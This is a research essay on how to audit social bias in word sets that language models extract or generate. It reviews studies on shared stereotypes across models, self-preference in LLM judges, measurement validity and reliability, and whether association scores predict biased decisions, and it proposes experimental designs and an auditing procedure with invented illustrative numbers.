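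The study closest to word extraction is *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), because its models labelled text instead of choosing the better of two answers. They rated the same content as less professional, less educated, angrier and more toxic when it was written in African American English. The ratings shifted in the same direction across 19 models from nine organisations, and the paper warns that "switching models will not reliably eliminate these distortions".

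If extraction errors follow the same pattern, an auditor who replaces GPT-4o with Claude or Gemini will still get many of the same omissions. Choosing the most accurate extractor may not help either. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared models and prompts by how well their labels matched people's, using a score that combines precision and recall. Overall, that score was not significantly related to how much the labels distorted later results.

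### Why extraction may be safer than judging

Picking words out of a text is a narrower task than judging which of two good answers is better, a decision that style can influence. The model only has to report what the text contains. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model extracted specific facts about characters from machine-written narratives. The model agreed with a human reader in 96.4% of the cases where the reader thought the text gave a clear answer. The figure excludes unclear cases, and Grace's gratitude would probably be one.

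Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested self-preference without prose. Ten models selected sets of story requirements from a common pool, which resemble word lists more than essays do, and then rated each other's selections. When the models did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and they slightly favored selections made by others. Self-preference returned when the selections were labeled, because models gave higher scores to those marked as their own, even when the label was false. This supports the view that much self-preference depends on the wording of a text, but the models were rating lists, while an extractor has to make a list from prose.

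Pauli and colleagues give more direct evidence against the idea that shared stereotypes go unnoticed. Their judge, GPT-4o, detected the gender differences in messages by three newer OpenAI models as well as in those by other companies' models. Replacing it with Qwen2.5-72B gave similar results, with correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments. Human annotators, who checked the output of one Llama model, saw the same differences. Belonging to the same family did not prevent detection, at least when the prompt named 19 qualities to look for and showed both versions of the message together. An extractor given a single lesson has neither a list of qualities nor a second version to compare.

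The Bias Association Discovery Framework also gives no sign that Qwen3-32B under-reports associations in text from its own model family. In the two-character stories, Qwen3-32B helped to find 866 gender associations for Qwen3-8B, compared with 444 and 480 for the two Llama models. But Qwen3-8B may write more stereotyped stories, and a neutral extractor might have found even more associations in them. Without a second extractor, the counts can't show whether this is the case.

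Human curators share blind spots too, such as caste for an American team. But an auditor can recruit curators with different backgrounds, while finding language models trained on substantially different text is harder.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would have several writer models produce lessons from the same prompts, and several extractor models process every lesson. Human curators from different backgrounds would independently mark the traits in each lesson, without knowing which model wrote it. Their lists would be combined into a reference list, except for one curator's, which should be scored against it in the same way as the extractors' lists so that the study can measure how much a careful person misses.

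The main outcome is the share of human-marked words that each extractor misses. These invented miss rates show two possible results:

| Extractor | Own-model error: lessons by A | Own-model error: lessons by B | Shared error: lessons by A | Shared error: lessons by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Model B | 15% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Held-out curator | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

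If each model makes different errors, an auditor can avoid the extra misses by using a different extractor. If the models share the same errors, the own-model premium is zero, but both models miss twice as many words as a person does, and only human curators or another independent source would help. Researchers could not distinguish shared errors from good performance without including people in the study.

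Żatuchin's equation fits this design, with $y_{ij}$ as the share of words that extractor $j$ misses in lessons by writer $i$. Adding a term for pairs of different models from the same family would show whether using another model from the writer's family helps, so the study needs at least two models per developer. It should also include passages in which different writers express the same stereotype, to control for passages that are hard for any extractor.

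The second outcome is the bias score. A low score from a same-model pair is hard to interpret on its own, because that model may write less biased lessons. The regression used by Spiliopoulou and colleagues can account for this. It would use the score from the curators' list to predict the score from each extractor's list for the same lesson, then test whether same-model and same-family pairs score lower than predicted. The researchers should use one embedding model for all the scoring, then repeat it with an embedding model from another developer.

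Adding models would improve the study faster than adding text. Żatuchin calculates that a design with five models and 200 trials per pair has a 66% chance of detecting a five-point premium. Increasing the trials to 3,000 per pair raises this to 85%, while keeping 200 trials and using eight models raises it to 86%. The curators in the study by Peng and colleagues marked 31 traits in one lesson, so about seven such lessons per writer would supply 200 marked words. In practice the study would need more lessons than that, because misses within one lesson are not independent.

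No study of this kind appears to have been published. Hirota and colleagues came close when they changed the extractor for their 20 writer models, but they had no human word lists. A correlation across 20 models would also hardly change if an extractor were lenient only to its own family. A small version of the study could use the public stories that Qwen3-8B and the two Llama models wrote for the Bias Association Discovery Framework. Researchers could run a Llama extractor on the same stories and have people mark a sample from each writer.

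## How to check that a model-made word set measures the intended bias

Researchers usually test a model-made word set by checking whether it matches a list made by people, as Peng and colleagues did. A match shows that the model can do those people's job, but their list may itself be a poor measure. If a model reproduced Empath's "ugliness" list perfectly, an auditor using that copy would still count *fat* and *wrinkled* as signs of ugliness.

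### Measuring what nobody can observe

Social scientists face the same problem when they measure intelligence or social class. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the social scientists' solution, measurement modelling, to research on fairness in software. A researcher states how a construct, the thing to be measured, relates to something observable, and then tests the assumptions behind that link. For example, someone who measures the construct of socioeconomic status by income alone assumes that wealth, education and occupation add nothing. Bias in a text is also a construct, and a WEAT score from particular word sets is one imperfect way to measure it.

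Measurements can have random or systematic errors. If several people measure the same person's height with a ruler, their small mistakes average out. Heights on dating sites have a systematic error because men exaggerate more often than women and by more, so a comparison of men and women will be wrong however many profiles a researcher collects. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. A word list that changes every time the auditor runs the prompt has a reliability problem. A list of unpleasant words that includes *cancer* has a construct validity problem, because the score partly measures something other than the intended bias.

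*Undesirable biases in NLP*, by van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, points out that unreliable and invalid measures also need different repairs. If a measure is unreliable, the definition behind it may be sound and only the words may need work. A measure that is reliable but invalid may still be useful for another purpose.

### Reviewing the content

A reviewer can't judge a word set without a definition of the bias it should measure. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2024) defines social bias as the gap between the associations in a text and a set of reference associations. The auditor therefore has to specify which associations would count as unbiased. If women make up the same share of engineers in a text as in the job market, the text is unbiased relative to the job market but biased relative to equal treatment.

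Reviewers should check that each word belongs and that the list covers the whole concept. A leadership list of *boss*, *chief* and *commander* has no wrong words, but it leaves out persuading and mentoring. The review needs to be thorough, since the one person who checked Görge and colleagues' lists rejected just over half of the candidates.

The formula needs the same scrutiny as the word set. Bommasani and Liang criticise an earlier measure that, in its simplest form, sums the similarities of *scientist* to *man* and to *woman* when it should subtract one from the other. That sum cannot measure a difference between men and women, whatever words are used.

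### Stability

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 sets of static embeddings on the same text, changing only the random starting point. Most words kept similar gender scores, but rare words were less likely to. In one comparison, 0.1% of the full vocabulary had poor stability, versus 0.01% of the 10,000 most frequent words.

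They also checked whether the words within a set agree with each other, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha=\frac{t}{t-1}\cdot\frac{V-(v_1+v_2+\dots+v_t)}{V}$$

Here $t$ is the number of words in the set. Each word gets a gender score from each of several pairs, such as *he* and *she*. $v_i$ is the variance of word $i$'s scores across those pairs, and $V$ is the variance of the words' summed scores. If the words' scores rise and fall together across the pairs, alpha is close to 1. The six lists that Du and colleagues took from the original WEAT, including career and family, mostly had high alpha values.

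A high alpha is easy to over-read. If all the words have equal variance and an average correlation of $r$ with each other, the formula becomes

$$\alpha=\frac{t\,r}{1+(t-1)\,r}$$

If the average correlation between words is $r=0.3$, Cronbach's alpha is 0.68 for five words and 0.93 for 30. A model's list of 30 words will therefore have a higher alpha than a person's list of five, even if its words are no more strongly correlated. Synonyms also raise alpha, because they correlate strongly with each other without covering more of the concept.

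A model-made list can also vary with the wording of the prompt. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values. When they reversed the order of the answer options, 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on the racism scale stayed the same, as did 19% of Qwen2.5 7B's on the sexism scale. Both are small, older models, but a similar check takes little effort. An auditor whose prompt asks for words about "women and men" can run it again with "men and women" and compare the lists.

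Jung and colleagues had 150 people answer both the original and the reworded questions. They then checked whether each model was as consistent as those people, rather than perfectly consistent, and most were. The same standard suits word lists, because two careful people don't produce identical ones.

### Agreement with other measures

Agreement with an established measure makes a new one more credible only if the established one is trustworthy. Bommasani and Liang judged that no earlier measure of bias had passed rigorous testing, so they used a comparison with human readers instead. For eight professions, they compared an automatic count based on word lists with people's judgements of which gender each passage linked to the profession, and the two correlated strongly. Five researchers also judged 40 passages in a separate check of how well readers agree, and reached a kappa of 0.79.

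An auditor can check the word set against the judgements of people who read a sample of passages and mark which ones link a group to the trait. These judgements are a better reference than a second word list because people judge the text itself, including passages that express the trait in words that aren't on any list.

Agreement between tests is not enough to show that a word set measures the intended bias. In the study by Jung and colleagues, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47, as psychologists would predict. But neither score matched how the models behaved. Models with lower sexism scores tended to write more stereotyped reference letters, and models with lower racism scores tended to recommend neighbourhoods less equally to Black and white users.

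### Changing the bias on purpose

A measure of bias should change when the bias changes. To test this, an auditor can swap the nationalities of two students throughout a lesson and score it again. If the score depends only on the lesson, its sign should flip. Any part of the score that stays the same comes from another source, such as the embedding model's existing associations.

Suppose the gap between two groups' average association scores is 0.05 before the swap and −0.01 after it. If the lesson's contribution and the fixed part add together, the lesson contributes 0.03 (half the difference) and the fixed part is 0.02 (half the sum). Two-fifths of the original gap would not come from what the lesson says about the students.

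The auditor can also plant a stereotype in a quarter, half and all of the lessons and check whether the score rises. The planted sentences should avoid the words on the list, because otherwise the test only shows that the formula responds to those words. An irrelevant edit, such as changing the subject from algebra to geometry, should barely change the score.

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) checked their word lists with pictures in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. Their score compares a model's internal representation of each part of an image with lists of male and female words. It was near zero for an empty kitchen, and when they added a man or a woman, it shifted toward the correct gender where the person appeared. When they gave construction workers of no visible gender a pink hat, the male score fell by about half. Whether the hat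 result counts as a success depends on how the intended bias is defined, because the score reflects a convention about colour rather than anything about the worker.

### Do association scores predict behaviour?

Many auditors care about association scores because they expect a biased score to mean biased treatment. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* found that WEAT scores usually had no consistent relationship with bias in the programs built on the embeddings. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the WEAT scores and the measures of program bias mostly covered different biases. A WEAT score for mathematics and arts words, for instance, has little to do with whether a program assumes that "he" refers to the physician and "she" to the secretary.

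Researchers altered static embeddings to make 45 versions with more or less bias, then built programs on them. For each program, they took the WEAT word sets from the data used to test it. For the pronoun task, the word sets were stereotypically male and female jobs and the pronouns *he*, *him*, *she* and *her*. The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT scores and the program's bias.

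| Program | Words from the program's test data | Standard WEAT words |
|---|---|---|
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to (gender) | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Detecting hate speech (gender) | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Detecting hate speech (race) | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The first row is good evidence for choosing words that fit the purpose of the audit. The embeddings came from Wikipedia and nobody chose a word for its score, so the selection wasn't circular. The size of the correlation is less certain, because Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings with expanded versions of the word sets they then scored, so one intervention changed both measures. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero left a performance gap of about 0.1 between stereotyped and reversed sentences. The hate speech results show that matching the words may not be enough. Katô and Miyao suggest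 that a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful, which a test of single words can't reflect. All of these results concern an older technology that large language models have largely replaced.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested language models directly with a word association test. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and two names, such as Julia and Ben, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. If the model gives Julia three of seven wedding words and Ben six of seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. The maximum is 1, and zero means no bias. The formula printed in the paper instead divides by the number of words each name received, which gives 0.35 for the same answers. In one variation, a language model generated the attribute words.

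In a second test, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, who will run two workshops, and then recommends which of them should lead the one on weddings and which the one on management. Bai and colleagues ran both tests on eight models and found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes in each.

They measured the link between the two tests mainly in GPT-4. Each one-point increase in the word association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.12 to 3.38. If the model chose the stereotyped option half the time at a score of 0, it would do so 73% of the time at a score of 1. Scores from OpenAI's embedding models also predicted the decisions, but less well.

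This link may be stronger than an auditor would find elsewhere. Both tests were in one prompt, so GPT-4 assigned *wedding* to Julia or Ben before it chose a workshop leader, and it may just have stayed consistent with that assignment. The decisions also mirrored the word lists by design, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. When GPT-4 judged one person at a time, its answers were less biased. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones often reason before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such reasoning lowered bias on the same word test in some cases but not all.

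In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) ran the two tests separately on eight more recent models. In one test, the models estimated how likely people with certain Chilean surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. In the other, they scored applicants whose profiles were identical except for the surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for surnames associated with the elite than for common surnames, but its applicant scores differed by only 0.01 points. In five of the eight models, the surname's effect on scores was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

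The correlation between association and decision was 0.20 across the eight models and 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair. The first figure is almost uninformative, since a rough 95% interval runs from −0.59 to 0.79. Hardly any model treated the applicants differently, so even a perfect measure of the tendency to discriminate would show a weak correlation. The firmer result is that a model can make a strong association and still not use it in a decision when an applicant's profile contains better evidence. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 little information besides the names and profiles it had invented, so both studies may be right.

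Marin-Llobet and colleagues went beyond correlation by changing a model's representations. They used word lists to compute the direction that runs from male terms to female terms, and removed it at one middle layer. They then made the model guess the gender of people in pictures where gender wasn't visible. The share of nurses it labelled female fell from 65% to 30%, while the share of firefighters stayed at 0%. The test used one small model from 2024 and 20 pictures per job, and it measured forced guesses about pictures rather than decisions about job applicants. Still, it shows that the direction computed from the word lists can affect the model's output.

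### A procedure for auditors

An auditor can combine these checks as follows:

1. Write down the groups, the trait, the kind of text and what no bias would look like, before seeing any list.
2. Save the prompt, the exact model version, the settings and every output, including the words that reviewers later reject.
3. Have at least two people work separately. Each notes down their own words first, then reviews the model's list and produces a final one.
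4. Score the model's list and each reviewer's list on the same text with the same formula.
5. Repeat with reworded prompts, with an extractor model from another developer, and with random halves of the list.
6. Publish the lists and the full range of scores.

The gap between the reviewers' scores is the standard for judging the model's list. If the model's list scores closer to each reviewer's list than the two reviewers' lists do to each other, it is comparable to a list from one more person. Two reviewers give only a rough standard, because if reviewers' scores follow a normal curve, one pair in ten will differ by less than a fifth of the curve's standard deviation by chance. A third or fourth reviewer is therefore worth adding. The reviewers write down their own words first because two people who only prune the model's list will share its omissions.

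The standard deviation of the average across all possible halves of a word list equals the standard error the full list's average would have if its words were a random sample from a much larger pool. Random halves therefore show how much the score depends on which words are in the list.

It is hard to check a model-made word set without human effort. According to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who use models to rate words, there is "little point" in generating such ratings without data to check them against. If the words come from the text under audit, the auditor should choose and review them using one part of that text and compute the scores on another.

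### When the sign changes

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a set of lessons links leadership to men more than to women. The auditor defines leadership as "guiding other people's work" and no bias as equal association with men and women. A model proposes eight words for leadership. The table gives each word's lean, which is positive if the word is closer to the male terms than to the female terms. All the numbers are invented.

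| Word | Lean | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *command* | 0.06 | keeps | |
| *director* | 0.05 | keeps | |
| *decisive* | 0.04 | keeps | keeps |
| *strategy* | 0.02 | keeps | keeps |
| *delegate* | −0.01 | keeps | |
| *mentor* | −0.03 | | keeps |
| *organiser* | −0.04 | | keeps |
| *inspire* | −0.05 | | keeps |

For simplicity, we assume that neither reviewer adds a word and that the comparison list of non-leadership words has an average lean of zero. The average lean of the leadership words then equals the WEAT gap before it is divided by the standard deviation, and that division can't change the gap's sign.

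| Version of the list | Average lean |
|---|---|
| Model's list | 0.005 |
| Reviewer 1 | 0.032 |
| Reviewer 2 | −0.012 |
| Reworded prompt | 0.011 |
| Another extractor | −0.006 |
| All 70 halves of the model's list | −0.033 to 0.043 |

Of the 70 halves, 43 have a positive average, 23 have a negative average and four average zero. The reviewers' lists score 0.044 apart, and the model's list scores between them, 0.027 from one and 0.017 from the other. The auditor may conclude that the model's list is about as defensible as either reviewer's, and that the direction of any link between leadership and gender in these lessons depends on which words are chosen to represent leadership.

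The average of 0.005 is near zero because words with opposite leans cancel out, so the auditor should not report it as a slight male leaning or call the lessons unbiased. The definition of leadership allowed Reviewer 1 to read it as authority and Reviewer 2 to read it as developing people. The lessons may link men to authority and women to developing people, which could be a stereotype worth reporting. Because the auditor noticed this pattern in the scores, it needs to be tested on new lessons, with a separate word list for each meaning.

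If every version had scored between 0.02 and 0.05, the auditor could have reported a male leaning in that range. The range would still reflect only how the score varies with the choice of words, and different lessons from the same writer model could produce other scores.

### A study that changed its word lists

Few researchers repeat their analysis with other word lists, but Marin-Llobet and colleagues did. They found that models asked to guess a person's gender from an ambiguous picture usually answered "male", even for some jobs held mostly by women. For several of these jobs, such as florist, the internal score leaned female, a result that depends on the words used to define "female".

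| List | Words per gender | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 21 | Roles, pronouns and adjectives, such as *mother*, *she* and *feminine* |
| Roles only | 28 | Family and role nouns and pronouns |
| Names only | about 100 | First names, such as *Mary* and *James* |

The names-only list is the most useful check. The main female list includes *pregnant*, which has no male counterpart, so a picture of a nurse in a hospital might score as female partly because hospitals treat pregnant women. First names avoid this problem but introduce others, such as differences in age and ethnicity.

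The paper presents the two extra lists as a check that the results don't depend on the choice of words, but it reports no scores from them. Readers can't tell whether the female leaning for florists shrank or disappeared when only names defined the genders. The published main list also seems incomplete. One robustness test used the 50 closest entries to each part of an image, but the printed lists contain only 42 words in total. The paper calls them "representative", so the working set was probably larger, and anyone repeating the study would need the full set.
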